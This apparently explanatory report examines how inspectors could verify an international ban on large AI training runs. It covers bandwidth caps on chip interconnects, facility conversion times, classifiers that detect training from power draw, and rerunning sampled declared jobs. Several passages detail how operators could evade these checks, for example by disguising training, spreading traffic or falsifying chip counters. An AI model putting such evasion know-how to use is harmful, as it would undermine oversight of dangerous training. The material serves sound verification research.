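Weather centres have little to keep secret, but nuclear-weapons laboratories run some of the largest simulations in the world on software that they will not show to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues describe the American doctrine that information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it. Without the code, inspectors cannot check the operator's account of what the machine is doing or rerun a sample of its work.

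The United States uses El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, for this purpose. It performs 1.742 × 10^18 calculations a second, according to Service to America Medals' *Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and Computing Team*. On that 64-bit speed alone, it counts as about 7,000 H100-equivalents under the draft, 440 times the limit for an uninspected cluster. Its AMD chips do low-precision arithmetic much faster, so its true H100-equivalent count is considerably higher.

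Limiting a supercomputer like El Capitan to 64-bit arithmetic would not make it safe to exempt, because it could still perform 10^24 operations in less than a week. The United States and China would each have reason to fear that the other's weapons laboratory was hiding a training run.

For sensitive facilities, Article VII(5) allows more automated verification, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when they do enter. According to the commentary, militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but somebody must still verify that their data centres are not used for dangerous AI work. The commentary leaves the method to negotiations between the Executive Council's members, the Technical Body and the operators. Unequal treatment could also, according to the commentary, make the agreement look unfair.

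Automated verification is difficult when neither side trusts the other's equipment. A foreign monitoring device inside El Capitan could leak weapons data, and the other country would have no reason to trust a device that only American engineers had examined. The two sides might jointly build a simple device that reported only whether the low-precision units were on, but El Capitan could still train AI models in 64-bit arithmetic.

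The commentary describes an older arms-control method, perimeter monitoring, in which inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories without going inside. According to the commentary, similar monitoring of a data centre would give only some clues, from power draw, heat and network traffic. Guarding the gate would help even less, because a trained model with 70 billion parameters fits on a thumb-sized drive and is much easier to smuggle out than a missile.

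The two countries could instead run weapons simulations only on processors that are poor at AI. El Capitan's processors are good at AI, so it would have to be replaced, which would be expensive and would probably set back the weapons programme. The countries would more likely exempt weapons computers from inspection and police the exemption through espionage. The governments best able to build superintelligence would then have the largest unverified computers.

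### How simulation partly replaced nuclear tests

Weapons laboratories are also a precedent for letting permitted computing replace part of a restricted activity, in this case explosive nuclear testing. The United States stopped such testing in 1992. Congress then set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the arsenal without it, according to the Department of Energy (2015). In August 1995 President Bill Clinton announced support for a treaty banning all nuclear explosions and said the weapons laboratories had assured him they could maintain the arsenal without testing.

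Laboratories had previously relied on explosions to confirm that a design worked. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes how they came to rely instead on simulations that scientists checked against experiments, with a dedicated supercomputer for each laboratory. The experiments included plutonium tests in Nevada that stopped short of a nuclear chain reaction. By 2012 the programme's aims had grown to include designing weapons as well as assessing and certifying them, according to a Los Alamos presentation (Webster, 2012). Livermore now expects to certify a new warhead, the W87-1, without an explosive test (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025).

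Faster computers have steadily improved the simulations that substitute for nuclear tests, without any change to the test ban. Before El Capitan, the programme could run about one of its most advanced simulations a month, and now it can run hundreds a year. Similarly, a list of permitted computing uses could allow more useful work without changing, as the permitted machines and programs improved.

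Still, simulation has replaced only part of what nuclear testing did. The National Academies' *Role and Importance of Exascale and Post-Exascale Computing for Stockpile Stewardship* (2023) notes that a calculation covering every relevant scale of length and time is not yet possible, so scientists simplify the physics and compare the results with experiments. They can also check their models against records from more than a thousand American tests. A country that had never tested a weapon would have much less reason to trust its simulations. Under an AI ban, companies' existing knowledge of earlier training runs would be the nearest equivalent to those records, and it could help them choose a design for a larger model before they were allowed to train it.

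A country can study a bomb on a computer without breaking a ban on explosions, because a simulated explosion releases no energy. A full simulation of an AI training run, however, would perform the same arithmetic as the real run and produce the trained model.

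## Restricting hardware so that a facility cannot train large models

Inspectors could alter a data centre so that it runs existing models well but trains large ones very slowly. They would then not have to identify every workload. Article VII(4) of the MIRI draft allows limits on the chips' precision, speed and memory bandwidth, and on the links between them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Five limit bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link), and only two limit the rate or precision of operations.

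Slowing the links between chips is a popular proposal because, according to Scher and colleagues, training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much higher bandwidth than inference. Chips joined by slow cables could therefore be used to run trained models but not to train large ones.

### One training step on 1,000 chips

Developers usually spread training over many machines by data parallelism, in which several copies of a model each process different data. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 125 servers, each with eight H100s and one copy of the model. In each step the servers process 4 million tokens, or 32,000 each:

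1. **Forward pass.** Each server runs its copy on its own tokens and measures the error in the predictions.
2. **Backward pass.** The server works back through the layers and computes a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates how changing the parameter would affect the error.
3. **Exchange.** The servers average their 125 sets of gradients.
4. **Update.** Every server applies the same averaged gradients to its parameters.

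The exchange keeps the copies identical. They would drift apart without it, as *Agora* (2026) explains in a discussion of training over the internet.

In a common method, the servers form a ring and cut their gradients into 125 pieces. Each server passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes on the sum. After 124 rounds the sums are complete, and another 124 rounds distribute them. Stored at 16 bits each, the gradients take up as much space as the model:

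- Gradients: 3 × 10^10 parameters × 2 bytes = 60 GB
- Data sent by each server: 2 × 124/125 × 60 GB = about 120 GB
- Time at 25 Gbit/s, or 3.125 GB/s: about 38 seconds

The arithmetic is much quicker. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about 40% of an H100's peak in FP16:

- Work per step: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^6) = 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP
- Time on 1,000 chips: 7.2 × 10^17 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 1.8 seconds

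The chips would be idle for most of each step, so training would take about 21 times as long. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 20 months instead of 29 days. A standard H100 training server avoids this delay with eight 400 Gbit/s links, which together finish the exchange in about 0.3 seconds.

A server that only runs the finished model needs to send very little data. If it generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, at about two bytes per token, it sends 4 kilobytes a second. Training at full speed would require sending about 66 gigabytes a second, roughly 16 million times as much.

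### Where to set the limit

The MIRI draft also uses 25 Gbit/s as a threshold, counting machines linked at higher speeds as one cluster. A cap at that speed would slow ordinary training, but a cap meant to withstand deliberate evasion has to be far lower. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked out a possible cap from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They imagined a data centre divided into pods of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods.

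Ordinary training would send 131 gigabytes a second out of each pod, and as much back in. Inference would need at most 85 kilobytes a second, even if the pod did nothing but read prompts. Scher and Thiergart assumed that more efficient methods could cut training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggested a cap of 1 Mbit/s, or 125 kilobytes a second, which would still make training with those methods about 100 times slower.

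The owner could try dividing the model's layers among the pods, so that only intermediate results cross the slow links. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 pods would process 12.5 tokens a second this way, or 1,250 if compression and similar methods made training a hundred times faster. Llama's training processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

A permanent cap of 1 Mbit/s would be impractical because loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Another option is to load models through a server that inspectors trust, which would check the file first. Loading sends data only into the pod, so fast traffic out of it would be suspicious.

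Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested bandwidth limits on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and video generation stayed lower because each video took so long to compute. A limit of 1 megabyte a second allowed all three kinds of inference and made ordinary training impractically slow. Scher and Thiergart's cap, one-eighth as high, would have slowed the image generator.

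The test involved four chips and small models, so it is weak evidence about a commercial data centre. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured traffic with software on the machines under test, a method they describe as trivial to spoof. A limit built into the network equipment would be harder to evade, though inspectors would still have to look for hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart note that a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone connection could carry enough data for some forms of distributed training. They suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

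Encryption could replace some of this physical security. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe encrypted links that would let chips communicate only with approved partners, which would limit how many could work together. Inspectors could instead record traffic without limiting it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that recording equipment would add less than 0.01% to the cost of a data centre if installed on its outside links, and about 0.2% to 1.5% if installed on its internal links, which carry far more data.

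### When inference needs fast links too

Training and inference differ most clearly for a model that fits on one server. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s, because it takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter and the eight chips have 640 GB of memory. Larger models are often mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Operators spread the sub-networks over many chips, and tokens' intermediate results travel between the chips at layer after layer.

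Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that dozens to the low hundreds of chips must communicate quickly. Lucid Computing's blog post *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* assumes a full rack of 72 chips for a model with an estimated 6 trillion parameters.

Many large operators also run prefill and decode on separate machines, because reading a prompt mostly needs arithmetic and generating a reply mostly needs memory bandwidth. The first machine must send the second its stored attention data for every token of the prompt. A typical model with 70 billion parameters stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers:

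80 layers × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes = about 330 kilobytes per token

For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, that comes to 2.6 GB. A 25 Gbit/s link could carry it in under a second, but at 1 Mbit/s the user would wait almost six hours, so both machines would have to be in the same pod.

Inspectors can accommodate these uses by allowing larger pods, but a larger pod can also do more training without any outside connection. At FP8 and 50% utilisation, as the MIRI draft assumes, 128 H100s perform 1.27 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A pod of this size would pass the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in nine days and the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in three months.

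Slow links therefore cannot enforce the draft's thresholds by themselves. They are better suited to preventing a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take one pod 25 years. Pods of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold, but they would be too small to run the largest models now in use.

The restriction would also hamper permitted work other than chatbots. In a numerical weather forecast, each processor handles one region and exchanges conditions with its neighbours after every time step, so a forecast spread over several pods might run very slowly. Training a large genome model under an exception would also require more than one pod. Inspectors would have to exempt these jobs from the restriction or reserve part of the facility for them, with fast links and closer supervision.

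RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives some idea of how stricter isolation limits a facility's uses. Its proposed facilities use one-way links and fixed software to protect models from theft. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

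### Training with less communication

Researchers have published ways to train with much less communication. Each group of chips generally trains alone for many steps, then shares only a compressed summary of its changes to the model. Scher and Thiergart's factor of 10,000 comes from exchanging data 100 times less often and sending 100 times less data each time. They call the figure rough, partly because the two savings come from separate experiments.

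Applied to the 30-billion-parameter model, the same savings would have each server send 1.2 GB every 100 steps, or every three minutes of arithmetic. The effect of a limit then depends heavily on its level:

| Limit on each server's outside link | Time for one exchange | Time for a run of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 0.4 seconds | About a month |
| 1 megabyte a second | 20 minutes | About 7 months |
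| 1 Mbit/s | 2.6 hours | More than 4 years |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one such method and cut the traffic between their servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They could still recognise the training from bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, but an operator trying to hide it would probably spread the traffic more evenly. Sending 100 gigabytes without triggering their second alarm, set at 2 gigabytes an hour, would take about two days. The original run probably took an hour or two, judging by its traffic, so a limit on total volume would still slow training considerably.

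The methods also work on fairly large models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, with contributors who did not need approval in advance. Each contributor used eight B200 chips, and the software compressed their updates more than 146-fold. This does not prove that training would work under the strictest cap of 1 Mbit/s, since most internet connections are much faster than that. But it makes it hard to defend a limit based on the needs of ordinary training. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict further research into such methods, though anyone could still use those already published.

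Some kinds of post-training involve little communication. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate attempts, which looks like inference, and comparatively little to compute gradients. An adapter with 100 million parameters takes up 200 megabytes and would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in 27 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether link limits would stop either reinforcement learning or adapter training.

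### Caps on chip speed and memory bandwidth

The caps on chips in Article VII(4)(b) would work inside a pod, where link limits have no effect. How much the caps would hinder permitted work depends on which resource that work needs, as the example of the 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s illustrates.

If inspectors capped each chip at 10% of its FP16 speed, processing a prompt of 8,000 tokens would take at least 5.7 seconds instead of 0.6. Decode would slow down less because it needs little arithmetic. The two chips could still serve about 29 conversations at the full 48 tokens a second each, but an operator who wanted to serve hundreds at once would need more chips. The training run described above uses 40% of peak speed, so the cap would slow it only fourfold. An owner could compensate with four times as many chips, if the links allowed them to work together.

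Capping memory bandwidth at 10% of normal would slow permitted inference to fewer than 5 tokens a second per conversation. Training would probably slow down less, because a chip can use each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens. A memory cap therefore makes more sense for restricting the use of models that are dangerous to run than for preventing training.

The draft also allows a cap on the total number of operations. Such a cap would stop a long training run, but it would also stop ordinary services, which can perform as many operations within a few months. So inspectors would have to check regularly what the facility had done and then renew its allowance.

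Existing chips are poorly equipped to enforce caps reliably. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) writes that on-chip metering needs research and development. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and link traffic, but its designers intended them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

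Governments could also combine speed and bandwidth in one rule. The revoked American executive order on AI required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and 100 Gbit/s of networking, according to Ansari. A company could thus avoid reporting a cluster by using slower links, however many chips the cluster had.

### How quickly an owner could convert a facility

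An owner who decides to break the agreement can remove the limits. Conversion time, a term from nuclear inspection, is the interval between that decision and the completion of a prohibited run. With fast links already in place, most of it is the run itself. At FP8 and 50% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 10^20 FLOP/s:

| Hardware | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
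| One pod of 128 H100s | 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

These times assume that the owner has prepared the data and software in advance and that nothing breaks, so real runs usually take longer. The last column matters most because training a superintelligence would presumably take far more than 10^24 FLOP.

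Article V of the MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered chip cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. At the largest sites, a run of 10^24 FLOP could finish before they arrived. Inspectors would have to be on site already, with equipment that detects the change within minutes and the means to stop the chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12 days, in which the other states would have to notice it, agree on what it was and act.

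A software limit adds almost nothing to the time an owner would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, because the owner can switch it off. Removing cables adds more. Connecting 100,000 H100s to the first layer of network switches takes about 100,000 cables, one per chip. If 100 technicians each installed ten an hour, they would need about four days of round-the-clock work. The owner could instead reconnect just 10,000 chips in ten hours and reach 10^24 FLOP 28 hours later. Removing the cables would raise the minimum time from under three hours to about a day and a half, enough for inspectors to travel to the site.

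Removing the switches would add further delay, because a network for 100,000 chips needs several thousand of them and an owner could not easily buy that many without attracting attention. The delay would be shorter if the owner had hidden spares or could take switches from other data centres, so inspectors would have to track networking equipment as well as chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even if monitoring fails, because an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. A government that wants to comply with the ban can use this to stop a company. If the government decides to break out of the ban, it controls the power switch, so other states would have to cut the supply from outside.

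### Iran's Fordow plant

The Fordow enrichment plant, inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom, is a precedent for switching a dangerous facility to permitted work. It held about 2,700 centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium there for 15 years and to turn the site into a research centre. Iran kept 1,044 centrifuges in place and put the rest into storage under international monitoring. Of the 1,044, the deal assigned 348 to making stable isotopes for medicine and industry, with Russian help, and left the other 696 idle.

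The United States left the deal in May 2018. On 5 November 2019, Iran announced that it would resume enriching uranium at Fordow, and the next day it moved a cylinder of uranium gas to the plant. By 9 November inspectors had confirmed that enrichment was under way. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 20% there, and in 2022 to 60%, much closer to the roughly 90% typical of weapons.

The inspectors detected the change at once but could not stop it. The deal had removed more than half of the centrifuges so that a conversion would take longer, but the remaining ones could be returned to their earlier use within days. The deal was stricter about the unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. Iran removed the reactor's core vessel in January 2016 and filled it with concrete, and the reactor had not operated by the time Israel bombed it in June 2025.

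Throttling a data centre's switches leaves its most valuable equipment intact, so it resembles the Iran deal's restrictions on the Fordow enrichment plant more than those on the Arak reactor. Scher and Thiergart cite the American withdrawal from that deal as an example of the political change that could undo link limits. They think a restriction meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent than one that relies on networking equipment. Manufacturers could build chips that connect quickly only to a small, fixed group of others, but owners would have to replace the chips they already have. States would also lose the chance to resume large training runs quickly if researchers found a way to make them safe, which Scher and Thiergart see as an advantage of removable limits.

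## Recognising workloads from power draw and chip telemetry

Workload classification means inferring what kind of work a chip is doing from signals such as its power draw, without seeing code or data. It is one way to notice quickly that a data centre has switched to prohibited training. A hospital could accept this monitoring without showing anyone a patient record.

### The pattern that training leaves

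Inference consists only of forward passes. Training adds the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and the optimiser update, which changes the parameters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the update distinguishes training from inference most clearly. The update mainly moves data in and out of memory and needs little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly before the next training step begins.

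Chips that train together also stop computing at about the same time to exchange gradients, so the facility's power draw rises and falls in a fairly steady rhythm. The run on 1,000 H100s described earlier, with 1.8 seconds of arithmetic and 0.3 seconds of exchange per step, would repeat this cycle about every two seconds. A chatbot service usually has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. Training also uses more memory for the same model, because the chips have to store a gradient for every parameter.

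Total energy use is less informative than how power draw varies over time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference, and that an operator cannot avoid using this extra energy. But a meter measures energy, not tokens, so a facility that trains on a million tokens gives about the same reading as one that runs inference on three million.

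Energy use is also only a rough measure of computation, because some operations use more energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work on A100 chips could not be ruled out even with a perfect power meter. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's maximum computation at its declared precision. Under the strictest conditions considered, which included rerunning the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. For 1,000 A100s at full speed, that would still allow a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about 21 months.

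### Two classifiers taught to recognise training

According to Ansari, earlier classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where operators were not trying to hide anything. Three studies from 2026 also tested disguised training.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari published their study in June. Once a second, they recorded nine counters built into NVIDIA chips, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic between the chip and its host computer. Their 1,404 runs covered nine chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, and included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and idling. They then fitted a random forest, which combines the outputs of 400 decision trees, to predict whether a 30-second recording shows training.

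The forest classified 98.2% of the recordings correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training recordings and mistook 3.1% of the others for training. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to recordings from eight chip models, it was more than 99% accurate on a ninth model they had left out. Forests fitted to a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, so inspectors would need recordings from a range of hardware. No experiment used more than eight chips at once, and none used chips from AMD, Huawei or Google.

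In September, Gargiulo and Kulp published a study in which they measured current from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million samples a second. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their random forest classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

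The inference in these recordings consisted only of reading prompts. This made the test harder in one respect, because prompt reading is the part of inference that most resembles training. But Gargiulo and Kulp did not test token generation, so their result does not show how the classifier would perform on an ordinary chatbot service.

### A check fitted only to declared work

Both classifiers need examples of training workloads. Scher and Thiergart proposed a method that does not. Inspectors would record the permitted workloads on the operator's own chips, then investigate whenever later signals differed from those recordings. In November, Kimpson (2026) published a test of this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He found no earlier study that had tried it with external sensors.

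Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The only AI model he used was a small language model with 168 million parameters. His detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly divides recordings at random and measures how quickly each one ends up alone, which happens sooner for unusual recordings. He trained it only on recordings of the chip idling, reading prompts and generating tokens. The monitor checked the latest five seconds of current once a second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive checks looked unusual.

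On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, not counting 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The table gives detection rates for disguised training when the detector had no examples of that disguise.

| Study | Overall result | Hardest disguise |
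|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 92.2% on average across 20 types | 42.6% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three of four types | 48–88% |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% for all five types | At least 99.9% |

Gargiulo and Kulp raised their lowest rate to at least 98% by adding a separate test for the optimiser update. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught every type of disguise once they gave it examples, so inspectors would have to keep discovering new disguises before operators used them. Kimpson's rates are not directly comparable with the others because he did not test the kind of disguise that was hardest for both classifiers, and none of his disguises adapted to the detector.

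Kimpson also compared his check with classifiers built to Gargiulo and Kulp's design. He fitted one to labelled recordings from the same experiment, including the declared work, and it also caught all 188 episodes. He fitted another to separate recordings from the same chip and probe, and it caught only 0.6% of the hardest hidden run and mistook all the prompt reading for training. So classifiers also seem to need recordings of the operator's permitted work to be reliable.

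### What an alarm would mean in an inspected facility

An alarm from a classifier means that the chip is probably training a model, whereas an alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier raised no alarm.

A classifier therefore suits a rule that allows everything except training. Kimpson's check suits a stricter rule, such as Article VII(3) of the MIRI draft, under which chips stay off unless inspectors can verify their use. A facility that serves a single chatbot might need only a few recordings, but a shared facility that runs weather models, protein models and hospital software would need recordings of each, and new ones whenever a customer brought in a new kind of work. Kimpson did not test how the check performs as the number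 of recorded workloads grows.

Permitted training is a problem for both methods. The MIRI draft lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without approval, so a classifier would flag the hospital's legal fine-tuning. If inspectors added that fine-tuning to the recordings of declared work, prohibited training might also look normal. Inspectors would probably have to reserve separate chips for permitted training and count the operations there by other means.

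The monitor's reliability depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so inspectors would quickly notice that mistake. Other faults made the monitor miss hidden training but raised no alarms on declared work, so an absence of alarms does not prove compliance. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and test the monitor with work they know to be training.

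Reference recordings should also cover several days. A reference that covered four minutes of token generation on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear warhead verification, in which inspectors must establish that a template is authentic before they compare a warhead with it.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable for a single chip. If the same rate applied to every chip in a large data centre, the total would be unmanageable:

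- 100,000 chips running for one hour = 100,000 chip-hours
- 100,000 ÷ 8.8 = about 11,000 alarms an hour

If an inspector needed five minutes to dismiss each alarm, the facility would need nearly 1,000 inspectors on duty around the clock.

The true rate could be much higher or lower. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the single alarm came from that period. Kimpson monitored token generation for only 28.5 minutes on the test day. There were no alarms in that time, but this was only enough data to put the rate during token generation below 6.3 an hour, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, 100,000 chips would produce 630,000 alarms an hour.

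A longer test could show whether false alarms are rare enough for inspectors to handle. Suppose they can handle ten a day from 100,000 chips, or one per 240,000 chip-hours. If a test produces no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about three divided by the number of chip-hours observed. Inspectors would therefore need about 720,000 chip-hours of declared work without an alarm, which is a month on 1,000 chips. That would be too expensive for a small research team but not for a government.

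Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a similar problem. If it checked each of 100,000 chips every 30 seconds and had the same 3.06% error rate, it would produce about 367,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could require a higher probability of training before the classifier raised an alarm, but they would miss more training.

Inspectors could also wait for evidence to build up. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s takes 12 days, so they could ignore brief alarms and investigate only when many chips looked suspicious for hours. This works well only if false alarms are independent. If a classifier misreads a common workload, thousands of chips running it could all trigger alarms together.

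A single meter for the whole facility would avoid multiplying the error rate by the number of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates one. The program uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to find the rhythm of training and track it as it speeds up or slows down, which happens in real runs when chips overheat or network links become congested. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, it detected at least 96% of five-minute recordings of undisguised training. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second.

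Since a day contains 288 five-minute periods, a 1% error rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at an honest facility. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by combining the evidence:

1. **Compare.** For each five-minute recording, the program calculates *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 recordings from a facility doing its declared work that look at least as suspicious.
2. **Convert.** It turns *p* into a factor of 1/(2√*p*). A very suspicious recording, with *p* at 1%, gives a factor of 5. An ordinary one, with *p* at 50%, gives about 0.7.
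3. **Multiply.** It multiplies the factors together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

Five very suspicious recordings in a row would be enough to raise an alarm, since 5^5 is 3,125, but the effect of an isolated one would soon fade. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the method raised three false alarms. Against the hardest disguise, the program detected only 27% of five-minute recordings, but by combining the evidence from many recordings, the method identified 87% of runs within a day.

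This seems more practical than monitoring every chip separately, but it rests entirely on simulated data. The model of power use during training is based on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of power use during inference and have not checked it against a real facility. The method also assumes that successive recordings from an honest facility are independent, and a steady background workload could cause more false alarms.

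A facility's power meter would also pick up other work with a regular cycle, possibly including some physical simulations. If several permitted training runs were running at once, inspectors would struggle to tell which one produced the cycle and how large that run was. They would then have to examine individual servers or ask the operator for more information.

### Counters that an operator could falsify

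The counters Rahman and Tajdari use are convenient because every recent NVIDIA chip already has them and reading them does not slow the work. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot change the readings, and acknowledge that this would require protected hardware and digitally signed data.

Existing chips do not offer that protection reliably. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that these chips provide limited trusted telemetry and that a resourceful operator can modify them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's hardware security features in 2024. Fixing a flaw in the hardware itself could mean replacing millions of chips, so the paper also considers sensors separate from the AI chips.

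External sensors do not depend on the operator's software, but inspectors have to install and guard them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably mean a continuous presence on site, which the MIRI draft already requires. The volume of data is also large. At two bytes per sample, their probe produces about 20 megabytes a second, so 100,000 probes would produce 2 terabytes a second. Sampling 256 times less often would reduce this to less than 8 gigabytes a second, and in their tests it lowered accuracy only from about 97% to 95%.

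Inspectors could also compare a chip's own power readings with those from a meter at the wall socket. Rahman and Tajdari did this for one desktop chip and found that the two agreed fairly closely during ordinary work, with a correlation of 0.9. A large disagreement could indicate false readings, though a wall meter would not verify the other eight counters.

### Training and inference are becoming harder to tell apart

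One way to distinguish training from inference is to measure how many operations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. This ratio is high in training and low when a chatbot generates tokens. But when Rahman and Tajdari ran models on an H100 in 286 ways that involved no training, 101 fell within the range for training, including some that read prompts or recognised images. Their classifier therefore also uses how the signals change over time.

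Those changes may become less distinctive. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a busy group of machines reserved for reading prompts can develop a cycle like that of training, as can large batches of inference that no user is waiting for. Both are ordinary commercial uses, and a facility that ran many of them could set off alarms constantly.

Making a classifier more sensitive to disguised training can make it mistake other work for training more often. Kimpson tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings. The version fitted to examples of disguised training caught every hidden run he tried but classified all prompt reading as training. The version fitted without those examples misclassified only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed one hidden run completely.

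Power equipment can also blur the signal. Large training runs cause swings in power draw that can strain the electricity grid, so a data centre may have a legitimate reason to install equipment that smooths its demand. A meter at the edge of the site would then record much smaller swings. Inspectors could measure closer to the chips, but they would need more meters and more access to the building.

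Training now includes more inference, because reinforcement learning involves generating many attempts. A classifier might still recognise the weight updates between rounds of generation, but they would take up a smaller part of the recording.

This trend affects Kimpson's check less, because training only has to differ from the work the operator declared, not from every kind of inference. The check loses much of that advantage if the operator declares varied workloads, and inspectors still need another way to confirm the declarations, such as rerunning samples of the work. Power readings would look much the same whether a permitted model was answering patients' questions or doing AI research.

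## Declaring workloads and rerunning samples to check them

Power readings can reveal that a chip is doing undeclared work, but not which model it ran or what the model produced. The MIRI draft therefore also provides for declarations by operators and for recomputation, the rerunning of declared work on trusted machines, but it leaves the procedure to the Coalition Technical Body. Published research suggests one with seven steps:

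| Step | What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Inspectors record hashes of the model and the code that runs it | Which files the operator has promised to use |
| Declare | The operator names the model, code, chips and running time for each job | A specific claim that inspectors can test |
| Record | The operator logs inputs and outputs, and gives inspectors a hash of the log | That nobody changed the log afterwards |
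| Sample | Inspectors choose jobs from the log at random | That the operator could not prepare only the jobs inspectors would see |
| Rerun | Trusted machines repeat those jobs with the registered files | What each declared job should have produced |
| Compare | Software compares the two results, allowing for rounding | Whether the declared job explains the recorded output |
| Investigate | Inspectors repeat failed checks, examine the chips and question staff | Whether a mismatch was a fault or a violation |

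If a rerun matches the recorded result, the declared job does produce that result, but the chips may still have spent their time on something else. An operator could compute the answer to a common question once, save it, and declare that the chips had computed it a thousand times, and every rerun would match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, suggests that inspectors search for near-duplicate jobs and accept only a few. A match also cannot show whether a correctly declared job had a permitted purpose.

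### How many jobs to rerun

Suppose a fraction f of the jobs in the log is false, inspectors choose k jobs independently, and every false job fails its check. Each choice misses the false jobs with probability 1 − f, so the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

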